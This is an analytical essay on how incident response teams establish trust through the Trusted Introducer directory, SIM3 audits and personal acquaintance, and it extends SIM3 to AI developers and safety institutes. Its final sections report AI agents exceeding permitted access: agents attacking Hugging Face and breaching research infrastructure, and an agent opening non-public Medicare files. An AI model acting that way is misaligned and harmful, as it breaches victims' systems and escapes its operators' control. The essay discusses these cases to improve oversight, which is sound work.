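The Polish hospital's team could decide whether to trust the Dutch and Portuguese teams by looking them up in the directory and relying on the checks behind their status. If one of its analysts had known someone on those teams for years, it could phone that person instead. Most people in incident response seem to prefer the phone call, but the Polish team has never met anyone on either team, which is normal in a community of 500 teams.

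### Identity, competence, discretion and goodwill

When the Polish team sends its evidence to the Dutch team, it trusts the Dutch team in four respects:

- **Identity:** the people who receive the evidence really are the Dutch team.
- **Competence:** they can copy the server's disk properly and in time.
- **Discretion:** they will not let others learn that the hospital is still open to attack.
- **Goodwill:** they will take trouble over a stranger's problem, even on a busy night when their own constituency is safe.

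CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes a widely used framework by Mayer and colleagues that divides trustworthiness into ability, integrity and benevolence, which correspond roughly to competence, discretion and goodwill. Response teams also have to verify identity, because they mostly deal with each other at a distance and an attacker has good reason to impersonate one of them. According to CREST, some researchers regard beliefs about ability as fairly rational and beliefs about integrity and benevolence as more emotional, and the emotional ones have more influence on behaviour. If that holds for incident responders, an audit report may do less to persuade an analyst to trust another team than meeting its members socially.

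The table compares what the Trusted Introducer (TI) and personal experience can contribute to each kind of trust.

| Evidence | Identity | Competence | Discretion | Goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' vote | Some, if the supporters know the team | Little | No member has objected because of a leak | Some |
| TI's data check | Strong | None | A written promise | None |
| SIM3 audit | Strong | Written procedures, staffing and training, plus a day's discussion | Approved rules for handling information | Little beyond attendance at meetings |
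| Years of working together | Strong for a familiar voice, weak for an unsigned e-mail | Strong for the kinds of incident they have handled together | Some, but many leaks stay hidden | Strong, but towards a person more than a team |

Discretion is the hardest quality to establish, even for old friends, because a team whose secret leaks often never finds out who leaked it. Suppose a careless team leaks one in 20 of the reports it receives, and the sender traces one in five of those leaks. Each report then has a 1% chance of ending in a leak that the sender can trace to the team. After 30 reports, the careless team still has a 74% chance of a clean record (0.99 to the power of 30), so a clean record over 30 reports is only weak evidence that a team is discreet.

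Personal acquaintance also lets you judge someone's discretion by how they talk about third parties. An analyst who tells you about another team's breach over dinner will probably tell other people about yours.

The four kinds of trust also differ in how easily one team can pass them on to another. Identity is the easiest, since one person can check a passport and sign a key so that others don't have to repeat the check. An auditor can pass on a judgement of competence, though the TI publishes only the resulting status. Goodwill hardly transfers at all, since a Dutch analyst who would get up at night to help a friend in Lisbon has no such reason to help a stranger in Warsaw.

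### Why acquaintance does not scale

A group of *n* teams contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Twenty teams form 190 pairs, and 500 teams form 124,750. Having 25 times as many teams therefore means having more than 650 times as many relationships.

If 500 teams relied on personal acquaintance, each would have to get to know 499 others. TF-CSIRT meets three times a year, so a team that gets to know five new teams at each meeting will need about 33 years to meet them all. By then, most of the people it met first will have changed jobs or retired. A registry needs only 500 initial checks, one for each team, and then has to keep them up to date.

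In *Trusting Infrastructure*, Slayton and Clarke (2020) used archives and interviews with 17 people who had led the field to trace how the early response teams ran into this problem. During the Morris worm of 1988, American computer scientists phoned and e-mailed colleagues they knew, sometimes wondering whether a supposed patch was itself a virus or whether they were really talking to MIT. They stopped the worm and concluded that the "old boy" network had worked. A year later, when another worm infected computers around the world, scientists at different sites analysed it separately, and small errors kept them from noticing that they all had the same worm.

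By September 1996, FIRST had 59 members, with commercial teams the largest group. The next year, a task force on its future warned that maintaining trust would be a major challenge. When the Melissa virus spread in March 1999, FIRST took almost four days to collect its members' reports and summarise what was happening worldwide. That June, Kossakowski and Moira West-Brown of CERT/CC proposed replacing trust between individuals, which they called less reliable, with a system based on "global understanding/agreement".

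The number of pairs exaggerates the problem, though, because most teams never need most of the others. A team can also reach teams it doesn't know through those it does. *Improving cyber resilience worldwide* (Eugster, 2024) republished an Open Cyber Security Conference interview with Silvio Oertli, who chaired the TF-CSIRT steering committee. Oertli said nobody can know everything about cybersecurity, so it is more important to know "someone who knows someone" who can help in an incident. If each team knows 25 others, and each of those knows 24 more, a team could reach up to 600 others through its contacts, which is more than the whole directory. The real number would be lower because teams share contacts, but it could still include most of the teams it might need.

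This works well on a weekday afternoon. At night, the Polish team would have to wake the intermediary, who would then have to wake the Dutch analyst, and either might not hear the phone. When there is only an hour to respond, it is better to have the right number from the start.

Acquaintance also favours teams that can afford to travel. According to Slayton and Clarke, FIRST held no annual meeting in the Eastern Hemisphere until 1999, and many Eastern European networks lacked the money to form a response team, let alone send one to TF-CSIRT. Japanese teams made up for the distance by travelling often. Ken van Wyk, an early member of CERT/CC, said he had never been to one of FIRST's smaller technical meetings without at least half a dozen people from Japan. A new team in a poorer country can't travel that much, but it may be able to write down its procedures and have somebody check them.

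Formal recognition can be inexpensive. In 2004 APCERT, the Asia-Pacific community of response teams, approved a scheme that charged no fees and relied on paperwork, which its steering committee handled mostly remotely. A team became a general member if nobody on the committee objected within seven days, and could later find a sponsor for full membership. The Japanese national team effectively paid the costs as APCERT's secretariat.

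### What an introduction leaves out

An introduction through the Trusted Introducer (TI) gives one team a reason to start trusting another, but it does not show whether that team has kept confidences in the past. Stikvoort, who helped design the TI, told Slayton and Clarke that he sees it as "a boundary condition for trust" but not as a way to create trust, which happens "on a personal level". Kossakowski recalled a half-joke among FIRST members that they trusted a team only as far as they could throw its people.

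Dufková claimed more for the scheme than Stikvoort did, writing that the TI's approval lets other teams assume with confidence that a team has reached a certain level of maturity and functionality, and that this is important for building trust. The two views are compatible if the approval only covers what the TI checked. But teams can easily read more into it, so Stikvoort's more modest description seems the better guide for a team deciding what to send.

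In a blog post for Jisc, the British body for digital services in education, a regular at FIRST conferences since 1999 wrote that working relationships usually begin when one side spends some time on the other, then spends more if this makes its own life easier. On this account, the relationship rests on mutual benefit, and trust may develop later. Two teams might start with a list of suspicious addresses, continue with a malware sample, and share details about a victim only after a year or two.

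The Polish team has no time for this, but it can reduce how much trust it needs. It could send the Dutch team the address of the rented server, the times of the connections and a request to copy the disk, without mentioning a hospital. It would then need to trust the Dutch team's identity, competence and, to some extent, goodwill, but would hardly have to rely on its discretion. It can share the more revealing evidence once it has seen how the Dutch team handles the first request. This will not always work, since an investigator may need to know what to look for on the disk, and the copied files will probably reveal the victim anyway.

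### Interviews with response teams

Research on trust between response teams consists mostly of interviews. For *CSIRTs and Global Cybersecurity*, Tanczer, Brass and Carr (2018) interviewed representatives of response teams and argued that these teams form an "epistemic community", a group of experts who share technical knowledge, norms and ideas of good practice. This helps them cooperate across political divides where governments cannot. The argument suggests that shared professional norms are a source of trust besides friendship and certificates. Two analysts who have never met may trust each other a little because both know how professionals should handle another team's log files.

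At a workshop in Geneva, Leonie Tanczer described some results from 20 interviews. The workshop's live captions are the text of the Internet Governance Forum's *International Cooperation Between CERTS* (2017). She had learned that people go for a pint together to build trust. As groups of response teams grew, some split into smaller ones, for example to deal with financial matters, because sharing was harder in a very large group, particularly one that included political actors. Growing state involvement in response teams also strained networks that had taken decades to build.

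At the same workshop, Adli Wahid, a security specialist from the response-team community, said that teams run joint exercises partly to find out who will answer the phone on the other team. He wanted to be able to call a colleague at three in the morning without making him angry. An auditor can check that a team has an emergency number, but cannot create this goodwill or check how the person on duty will feel about a caller from another country.

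*Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025), a policy brief for the UN's disarmament research institute, drew on interviews and surveys with national teams from 12 countries and with three international bodies. It found that lack of trust was a systemic problem both within and between countries. Within a country, personal relationships were usually the first channel between teams, even where formal agreements also existed.

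The reasons given for distrust within countries include fear for a team's reputation, competition for funding and close ties between the national team and the military. Between countries, some teams share information only in return for something, or respond to a request only when the incident has reached their own constituency. These reasons mostly concern discretion and goodwill, the two kinds of trust that audits support least. Even if a team has excellent procedures, other countries may not want the ministry it belongs to reading their incident reports.

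Dominioni and Hinkel also found that personal relationships end when people change jobs. If the Portuguese team's best contact in the Netherlands leaves, most of the goodwill is probably lost, but the approved confidentiality rules and the emergency number remain. The brief recommends meetings, exercises and certifications to build confidence, but it does not separate their effects, so it cannot show how much certification adds to the other two.

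Studies within single countries have broadly similar findings. Steffensen and Gnanasekaran, who studied information sharing between response teams and Norwegian municipalities, call trusted personal networks a recognised and crucial factor. *The Impact of Organizational Structure and Technology* draws on interviews with 15 representatives of German state teams, and its recommendations include more service level agreements. Even teams in the same country, whose staff can easily meet, apparently benefit from writing down what they expect of each other.

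This is fairly weak evidence that acquaintance leads to better incident response. The interviewees reported their own impressions, and people who go to many meetings are likely to think meetings matter. None of these studies seems to have measured whether teams that knew each other closed incidents faster.

At the Geneva workshop, Maarten Van Horenbeeck of FIRST gave an example of what can happen when response teams have no relationship with each other. In about 2011, an Iranian team reported malware it called Stars. Teams elsewhere did not take the report seriously, and sanctions and similar obstacles prevented them from working with the Iranians. Some months later, researchers outside Iran obtained a sample and found that it exploited a flaw in a widely used word processor. Users around the world had gone without a patch during those months.

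A certificate might have made the Iranian report more credible, but it could not have lifted the sanctions. TI accreditation has the same limit. RU-CERT had been accredited for 17 years and was still suspended in 2022. Personal contact sometimes survives political conflict better. According to Slayton and Clarke, response teams from China, Korea and Japan took part in a joint exercise in 2004, while nationalist hackers in China and Korea were attacking Japanese networks over wartime grievances. The three governments agreed the following year that the teams should cooperate.

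### How the Trusted Introducer mixes the two

Trusted Introducer uses personal acquaintance at every stage, although its criteria look formal. A new team needs sponsors and supporting votes from people who may know it. The vote turns their private opinion into a status that strangers can look up, but if two sponsors like a team and misjudge it, the status will reflect their mistake.

In-person identity checks and the signing of encryption keys do the most to extend the benefits of a meeting to teams that did not attend. If a TI staff member has checked a Dutch representative's passport and signed her key, a Polish team can rely on that check without having met her. Slayton and Clarke conclude that this kind of infrastructure can partly replace personal trust, for example by letting teams that have never met rely on the authenticity of each other's messages. FIRST held a key-signing party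 at its 1996 conference and by 1998 required applicants to supply a key.

Certified teams must also attend at least three out of nine consecutive meetings, an unusual requirement for an audit scheme. Nine meetings take three years, the same as the term of a certificate, so teams must attend an average of one meeting a year. The rule gives them a chance to make friends with other teams but doesn't ensure that they do, since a team could send a different employee each time, and those employees might not talk to anyone. Still, people who meet once a year will at least recognise each other's names.

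When TF-CSIRT started its TRANSITS training course for new staff in 2002, it limited the course to two days because many employers would not pay for more. Participants soon asked for extra time to get to know each other, so the organisers added a social event on the Friday night. Andrew Cormack, who used to run the British academic team, estimated that at least half of Europe's incident responders have taken the course. Oertli said in his interview that most collaboration depends on personal contacts, and that TF-CSIRT also leaves time for socialising at its meetings.

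In 2002 seven accredited teams and the companies that ran the TI won European funding for eCSIRT.net, an early attempt to automate the exchange of incident data. Accreditation helped bring the partners together, but they still had to negotiate detailed agreements on how to fill in the shared data format before their computers could use the data. Outside such groups, most exchange of incident data remained slow and depended on trust between partners.

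### Whether a certificate predicts performance

The OpenCSIRT Foundation relies on certification to check whether a team performs as it claims, but SIM3 mostly measures how formally the team has organised its work.

The TI's tests of contact details and mailboxes come closer to measuring performance, as does the workshop, where the auditor can ask the analysts what they would do if the Polish hospital called. Both are useful, but preserving a disk at night is much harder than sending a short reply to a test message, and harder than giving a good answer in a meeting room.

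ENISA's reports, the SIM3 texts and the TI's guides don't seem to cite any study that compares teams' scores with their results, such as how fast they respond or how often they contain an intrusion. Most of this literature comes from people close to the model. Stikvoort co-wrote both the 2022 ENISA framework and the global framework based on it. *CSIRT Capabilities* (Kaskina, Taurins and Dufkova, 2015), a guide for national teams considering certification, draws on interviews with Stikvoort, Kossakowski and teams, most of which were already certified. These writers know the subject well, but people independent of the model would be better placed to evaluate whether it works.

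A certificate could predict performance even if the audit improved nothing. Certification takes time and money, so disorganised teams may never apply or may give up halfway. Certified teams would then perform better on average because they were better organised to begin with. That would be enough for the Polish team, which wants to know whom to call. It doesn't matter to the hospital whether the audit made the Dutch team good or only identified it as good. But a government deciding whether to pay for certification needs to know whether the process itself makes teams better.

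Not all the reasons teams seek certification favour this kind of selection. According to Kaskina and colleagues, some experienced teams want to demonstrate their maturity, and some new ones want an outside assessment. Others need to comply with government requirements, which can be very hard for a new team under pressure. National and governmental teams also want certificates for public relations, partly to show the "level of the country". A team that needs a certificate quickly for its ministry has an incentive to produce documents that satisfy the auditor and leave changes in its daily work for later.

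The TI could investigate much of this with data it already has. It could compare how quickly accredited and certified teams answer its reaction tests, and check whether teams answer faster after certification. It could publish the averages without revealing any team's scores. Reaction times are only a small part of incident response, but these comparisons would be better evidence than anything now available. At the start of an emergency, an outsider most needs to know whether a team can be reached.

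### DigiNotar and TRUSTe

Two cases from outside incident response show how certificates can mislead the people who rely on them.

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued the digital certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. It had passed audits by PricewaterhouseCoopers against a European standard for such companies. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke in and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all of them in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not disclose it. The public found out in late August, after an Iranian user's browser rejected the false Google certificate and he asked about it on a help forum.

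Fox-IT, the Dutch security company that investigated, found outdated software on the public web servers and no antivirus protection on the servers it examined. A single login with a weak password gave access to all the servers that issued certificates. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar in early September, and the company went bankrupt later that month.

DigiNotar's faults were basic, and testing the servers should have revealed several of them. The auditors had presumably concentrated on whether the company had the right policies and controls on paper. This one failure doesn't show that audits are useless, since many similar audited companies had no known breach that year.

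Similarly, a SIM3 auditor checks a team's rules for handling confidential information but does not try to break into its mail server. Certification does not even require the head of the team to approve its security policy. If intruders were already reading the Dutch team's mail, they would see the Polish team's evidence however well the analysts followed the rules. An auditor can also check that a company has a procedure for reporting a breach, but it is much harder to know whether its managers will use the procedure when the news could ruin them, as DigiNotar's silence illustrates.

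TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites could display to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared certified and uncertified sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for harmful downloads, spam and other abuses. About 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others, so visitors who took the seal as a good sign would have judged sites better without it.

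Edelman attributed this to adverse selection. An honest, well-known shop gained little from a seal because customers already trusted it, while a dubious site gained a lot. TRUSTe did not check applicants very thoroughly, so dubious sites could get its seal too. He found no such problem with BBBOnline, a competing seal with stricter checks.

The TI has some of the same conditions for adverse selection, because a well-known team may not need a certificate and an unknown one may want it for its image. But it is much better protected, since a team must pass the members' vote and the identity checks before an auditor looks at its documents. Visitors to a website also had no way of sharing their experiences, whereas response teams meet three times a year and would soon talk about a certified team that never answered its phone. Edelman's result is more of a concern for listing, where checks are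 light and some teams have apparently overstated their status.

TRUSTe also had trouble keeping its certificates current. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual review in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013, and the company agreed to pay USD 200,000 to settle. The TI also has overdue re-certifications, including one that is more than four years late, but it marks these teams as re-certification candidates, so an attentive reader can see that the process is unfinished.

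### Auditors who also coach

TI auditors help candidates close the gaps found in the workshop, and then judge whether the candidates have closed them. An auditor who has spent ten months coaching a team will find it hard to conclude that the coaching failed. For this reason, ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, forbids those bodies to consult for the organisations they certify.

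Several roles above the auditors are also concentrated in one organisation, the OpenCSIRT Foundation (OCF). It maintains and promotes SIM3, organises the TI's auditors, invoices the candidates and supports the steering committee that votes on the results. It also sells the training that auditors need. Stikvoort, who wrote the model, chaired the December 2025 course, which cost EUR 1,650, including two nights in a hotel.

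The copyright notice on the 2010 Trusted Introducer profile lists S-CURE and PRESECURE, the companies of Stikvoort and Kossakowski. Slayton and Clarke found that these companies had won every tender to run the Trusted Introducer up to 2020, apparently without serious competition. The people who defined what counts as a mature team were therefore also paid to help teams become mature and to certify that they had.

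The financial incentive to be lenient is small, however. If all 66 teams on the July 2026 list pay EUR 800 a year, certification brings in about EUR 53,000. Some 318 full members paying EUR 1,200 each for accreditation would bring in about EUR 380,000. The foundation loses very little income by turning down one candidate, while a scandal over a worthless certificate could damage the whole scheme. Loyalty to the model is probably a stronger influence than money, because an organisation that has promoted SIM3 for years is unlikely to look for evidence that high scores don't matter.

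Good arguments support the arrangement. Few people understand incident response well enough to audit it, and most of them already belong to the community. An outsider might accept a tidy emergency procedure that any practitioner would recognise as unworkable. Teams are also more willing to show sensitive documents to someone their peers know. The coaching serves the main purpose of certification, which is to improve teams. If the TI paid separate people to coach and to audit, the price would rise, and small university teams would probably be the first to drop out.

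DigiNotar's history supports this case to some extent. Its auditor was a large, independent accounting firm, but the audit still missed unpatched servers. If the TI had to choose, it would do better with auditors who know the work than with auditors who merely have no personal ties to the teams.

The steering committee can inspect the TI's archive at any time, and it has refused at least one team. But it normally relies on a report by the person who coached the team, so it may not learn what that person overlooked. The TI may be able to keep the coaching and still assess teams independently, because it already assigns two auditors to each candidate. One could coach the team, while the other took no part in the coaching and set the final levels. This would take perhaps a few extra days per team.

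## SIM3 applied to AI developers and AI safety institutes

SIM3 deals with incidents that involve computers, networks and the information on them. Stikvoort and colleagues write that users can often widen this scope without significantly affecting the model, and that SIM3 can cover a service or function as well as a team. Outsiders could therefore also use SIM3 to judge an AI developer (a company that builds advanced AI models) or an AI safety institute (a state body that tests those models).

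Nobody seems to have published an attempt to apply SIM3, or the entry rules of FIRST or the Trusted Introducer (TI), to AI developers or AI safety institutes. The mapping below is original analysis based on the SIM3 definitions. No auditor has tried it on a real team, and people who know the model well might judge some parameters differently.

The nearest published work could help a company prepare for incidents, but it does not seem designed to show strangers whether they can trust that company with their evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) helps companies assess and improve their AI security programmes, with incident response as one of several domains. *Defending AI Systems*, from CoSAI, an industry coalition for secure AI, adapts the standard American incident response life cycle to AI and advises organisations, for example, to list their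 AI assets and set up specialised response teams before an incident occurs.

### Which AI developers are already members

At least one leading AI developer, Google, belongs to FIRST, according to SecurityBrief US. Ransomware.live, a website that tracks ransomware attacks, also lists American response teams. Its list, updated on 18 July 2026, includes teams at Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Amazon, but none at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or xAI. The list probably draws on FIRST's membership, because many of the contact addresses contain the word "first". But it is not FIRST's own list, so a company missing from it may still be a member.

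FIRST's news items from late May to early October 2026 do not seem to mention an AI developer or AI safety institute joining, but FIRST may not announce every new member there.

The first 53 of roughly 500 entries in the TI directory, as TF-CSIRT published it in August 2026, include no AI developer among the host organisations. The entries appear to be in alphabetical order, so a team named after Anthropic should have been among them. Teams named after Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI would come later, so these entries don't show whether the directory includes them.

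No AI safety institute appears in that part of the directory or on the American list. An institute may not need its own membership, because SIM3 also allows indirect participation through an "upstream" team that serves it, such as a national CSIRT.

A victim would learn little about a developer's models from the developer's membership anyway. The Google team on the American list is the Google Information Security Team. Other teams can presumably reach it about attacks on Google's systems, but its membership isn't evidence that it could stop a Google model from causing damage elsewhere.

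### Security teams and model incidents

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the American standards agency NIST, divides AI incidents into two categories. In the first, somebody attacks an AI system, for example by stealing a model or corrupting its training data. In the second, an AI system causes harm because people misuse it or it malfunctions. NIST and CAISI, the American AI institute, plan to update existing cybersecurity practice for the first category and write new recommendations for the second.

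SIM3 can be applied unchanged to a team that handles the first category. A model is a set of files on a company's computers, and the team that protects those files needs a mandate, enough staff and an emergency number like any other CSIRT. It also needs people who understand AI, and SIM3 already leaves each team to describe the skills it requires. Carnegie Mellon University, the home of CERT/CC, created an incident response team for AI in 2023. According to Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon Software Engineering Institute Forms AI Security Incident Response Team* (2023), the team responds to threats and incidents involving AI and studies how to analyse them.

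The second category requires a different function. Suppose the Dutch team copies the rented server's disk for the Polish hospital and finds that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools, was controlling the server. The hospital needs the agent's developer to stop the agent and preserve the records of what it did. The developer's security team may be excellent, but nobody has attacked the developer, and the people who can stop the agent may work in another department.

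This function may not have a head, and safety researchers, product managers, lawyers and the staff who deal with abusive customers could each be responsible for part of it. Without a head, its written procedures stay at level 2 until senior management approves them. An auditor would probably discover that nobody heads the function in the first hour of a workshop, and that would itself be a useful finding.

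### Ten parameters for developers and institutes

The table applies ten SIM3 parameters to the function that handles harmful model behaviour. In the last column, "unchanged" means the SIM3 definition works as written, and "new content" means it works only if the organisation first settles something specific to AI. The last three rows are requirements that are not in SIM3.

| Parameter | AI developer | AI safety institute | Transfer |
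|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate (O-1) | Senior management assigns model incidents to a named function | The government gives the institute a role in incidents as well as testing | Unchanged |
| Constituency (O-2) | Customers, and perhaps outsiders whom a model could harm | The government, the public or the developers it tests | New content |
| Authority (O-3) | What the function may do to a running model | Probably only advice, unless a law or contract gives it more | New content |
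| Service levels (O-7) | How fast it answers reports from outside | How fast it answers developers and other public bodies | Unchanged |
| Incident classification (O-8) | Which model behaviour counts as an incident | The same, ideally in a scheme it shares with developers | New content |
| Staff resilience (H-2) | At least three people who can deal with a model incident | At least three people who may see the relevant findings | Unchanged |
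| Escalation to management (P-1) | To executives and the board | To the minister, and to the management of a developer | Unchanged |
| Emergency reachability (P-9) | A number for people who can act on a model | A number for developers and national CSIRTs | Unchanged |
| Secure information handling (P-11) | Victims' evidence and customers' conversations | Developers' secrets and test results | New content |
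| Work with peers (P-17) | Victims' response teams, institutes and other developers | National CSIRTs, developers and foreign institutes | New content |
| Power to halt a model | Needs someone on duty who may use it | Needs a contact at the developer who has it | Missing |
| Access to logs | Needs records of what each agent did | Needs an agreement on what a developer will show it | Missing |
| Storage of hazardous findings | Needs stricter rules than for ordinary incident reports | The same, for findings from several developers | Missing |

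The mandate parameter can stay unchanged for AI safety institutes, but it can be harder to satisfy than it looks, because an institute may have a clear legal mandate to test models and none to handle incidents. A law on testing would not help a developer that needs to know whom to call about an agent attacking a hospital. The institute should therefore score 0 for incident handling, not the 4 that SIM3 automatically gives a mandate set out in cybersecurity law.

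Constituency is hard for an AI developer to define because the people harmed by its agents may have no connection with it. Internet providers have a similar problem, since they serve their customers but receive complaints from strangers whom those customers attack. Stikvoort's first version of SIM3 addresses this under internet presence, which requires that mail to a team's abuse@ address reach either the team or people who know how to contact it. A developer could adopt the same requirement and publish separate descriptions of the people it serves and the people whose complaints it accepts.

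The victim still has to know where to complain. In the original example, the Polish team finds the right Dutch team by looking up the server's internet address. If an AI agent works from that server, the address leads to the hosting company, and the hospital may find nothing in its logs that identifies the developer.

**Incident classification** requires a team to decide what counts as an AI incident. Raunak and Cihon's working definition requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system has caused harm. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) uses a broader definition, which covers unexpected behaviour that departs from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds the risk that society or an organisation is willing to tolerate.

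Suppose an agent tries and fails to enter a system it has no permission to use. This could be an incident under the Japanese definition but probably not under the American one, because nothing was harmed. A developer could adopt either definition, have the head of the function approve it and get level 3. Two developers with the same score might therefore disagree about whether to tell anyone.

A failed attempt seems worth recording, since the next one may succeed. Cybersecurity definitions already cover near misses. Raunak and Cihon's definition for attacks on AI, taken from an existing cybersecurity playbook, includes events that imminently jeopardise a system. A SIM3 profile for developers should probably require level 3 for classification, compared with level 1 for TI certification, and include near misses in the minimum content.

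The Japan AI Safety Institute points out that an AI incident often looks like an ordinary cybersecurity incident until analysis of its cause leads to an AI system. A developer therefore needs a procedure for handing a case from its security team to the people responsible for the model. This procedure fits under SIM3 parameter P-7 (specific incident types), which covers incidents that need expertise the team lacks.

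**Work with peers** needs new content because a developer has to deal with several kinds of organisation. Parts of this already exist. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* describes how the company reports flaws it finds in other organisations' products. OpenAI prefers to use the vendor's security address or a private report, and it limits which staff can read the correspondence. A published policy like this would probably score 3 if the parameter covered only such flaws, but reporting a flaw is different from telling an organisation that the developer's agent has just exploited one.

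OpenAI also says that its staff and those of the British institute met about once a week from May to August 2025, while the institute was testing its safeguards. The two teams must now know each other better than most members of TF-CSIRT do, but this doesn't show that either could be reached at night. Developers also have some contact with each other through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which has an information-sharing agreement. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the agreement as "narrowly scoped".

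### Halting a model, reading its logs and storing findings

SIM3 requires a team to describe its authority but does not require it to have any particular powers. A team that is only allowed to advise other departments could therefore score 3 for authority. This is reasonable for a conventional team that coordinates the work of others, because its constituents can switch off their own machines. But if an AI agent is running on the developer's computers, a constituent such as a hospital can at best block it, and only the developer can stop it.

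A profile for developers should therefore require that someone on duty can halt an agent without an executive's approval, and that staff practise doing so. SIM3 already requires teams to practise emergency reachability, so the two exercises could be combined. The requirement doesn't work for a model that anyone can download, because the developer has no control over other people's copies. An auditor would instead have to ask how the developer warns the people who use those copies.

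An institute normally cannot itself halt a developer's model, so it needs the name and number of someone who can, and a way to reach that person's superiors if there is no answer. SIM3 already covers reaching superiors under escalation to management.

An agent's logs record what it did, such as which systems it contacted and when. Without them, a developer cannot tell whether its own agent carried out an attack that a victim describes. SIM3 has parameters for detection tools and for a list of the constituency's computers and software, but none for how long a team keeps logs or whether it may read them. Permission to read logs is a sensitive matter for a developer because they can contain customers' private conversations. If staff have to negotiate access during an incident, they may lose the first day of the response.

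The Japan AI Safety Institute proposes two criteria that correspond closely to these gaps. Observability is how far an organisation can monitor the basis for an AI system's decisions, its internal state and its data flows. Controllability is how far the organisation can limit the effects of the system's behaviour. An organisation needs both, because without controllability it can't stop the damage it observes, and without observability it doesn't know the cause and may shut down far more than necessary.

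These criteria apply mainly to the AI system, while SIM3 applies mainly to the people who run it. The Japan AI Safety Institute acknowledges in its slides that its document does not specifically describe organisational readiness. A developer could have good monitoring but nobody on duty to respond, or have staff on duty but no monitoring data for them to check, so it would make sense to assess both the system and the team.

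Hazardous findings are results that could help someone cause serious harm, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards. SIM3 relies largely on Traffic Light Protocol labels to protect confidential information, but a label is less adequate for hazardous findings. A leak of the hospital's evidence endangers the hospital until it has repaired its systems, whereas anyone with access to a model can use a leaked way around its safeguards until the developer finds a fix. For a downloadable model, there may never be a fix.

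SIM3's shared messaging parameter (T-3) even makes it slightly harder to restrict access to hazardous findings, because it opens the team's mail to every member. In a team with the minimum of three staff, all three would see every hazardous finding that arrives by e-mail, and in a large team it could be fifty people. A developer or institute would do better to keep such findings in a separate store, give access to a few named people and put only a short reference in the shared system.

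### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July, four days after the disclosure and a week after the attack ended.

SIM3 is relevant here even though the agents attacked an outsider, because they also got into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. Whatever one thinks about responsibility for models, that part of the incident fell within the ordinary duties of the company's security team.

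The detection process (P-5) is the parameter most likely to have exposed a weakness beforehand. An auditor could have asked how the company would notice that one of its agents was in a system it had no permission to use, and a vague answer would have made the gap obvious. An audit against the TI's published minimum levels might still have missed the gap, because those levels are low for detection and a process that looks only for human intruders would pass. A level 4 review of whether the detection tools are sufficient would have been more likely to find it.

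Checking authority and log access could also have revealed something, if a profile had included them. The auditor could have picked an agent at random and asked the staff on duty to show what it had done the previous day and how they would stop it. This check takes perhaps half an hour and doesn't require guessing what the next incident will look like.

Other parameters would probably have looked fine. A company of OpenAI's size can easily staff a three-person team, and it surely has managers, lawyers and a press office the team can escalate to. Emergency reachability is less clear. A phone number helps only if the victim knows whose agents are attacking it, and the dates do not show when the two companies first spoke. Hugging Face could in theory have phoned every large developer on 13 July and asked each to check its logs. But neither company appears on Ransomware.live's list of American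 response teams, updated that week, so Hugging Face may not have had the numbers ready.

OpenAI's president, Brockman, later wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the incident showed the company had underestimated what its models could do in real cyberattacks. A SIM3 assessment would almost certainly have missed this cause. SIM3 lets each team choose the incident types for which it writes procedures, usually the most common or most damaging ones. A team that doesn't expect its agents to break into another company has no reason to write a procedure for it, and an auditor who shares this expectation has no reason to ask for one.

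Tests of a model's capabilities are better suited to finding this kind of mistake, so an institute could help even without power over developers. If its tests show that a new model can attack real systems, the institute could tell the developer's incident responders which incidents to prepare for. A later SIM3 audit could then check whether procedures for those incidents exist.

### The Medicare files

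SBS News in September 2026 and The Straits Times in October reported a second case. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. These dates come from press reports, so they are less certain than the Hugging Face dates.

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
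| From the access to OpenAI learning of it | 44 to 74 days, depending on the day in August |
| From OpenAI learning of it to telling the government | 10 to 40 days |
| From the access to telling the government | 84 days |

The first delay again involves detection and logs. If a developer deletes its agents' logs after 30 days, it may not be able to find out what happened in a case like this, because the logs would have been gone for at least two weeks by the time anyone thought to look. An auditor could have discovered this in advance by asking how long the company keeps logs, but nothing in SIM3 would lead an auditor to ask.

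Classification may also have contributed. An agent that opens files and changes nothing may not have caused harm under Raunak and Cihon's working definition of an AI-induced incident. Their other category doesn't fit well either, since nobody attacked an AI system. For the Australian government, though, the event was plainly a breach of confidentiality. If a developer's staff use a list of incident types that doesn't cover such an event, they may set it aside as a curiosity. Whether this happened at OpenAI is unknown, but an auditor could have tested for it by describing a similar case and asking staff how they would classify it.

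The second delay shows a larger gap in SIM3. A team has two working days to reply to a peer team, but that period starts only when the peer reports something, and the Australian government could not report an intrusion it didn't know about. A developer could therefore take 40 days to tell a victim and still meet the SIM3 minimum for service levels.

Responsibility (O-4), which the table leaves out, comes closer because an auditor could have asked whether the function was expected to notify victims outside the company. But an approved document that didn't mention these victims would still satisfy SIM3. The parameter for working with peers has a similar weakness, because a developer can define its peers as other developers and leave out national CSIRTs.

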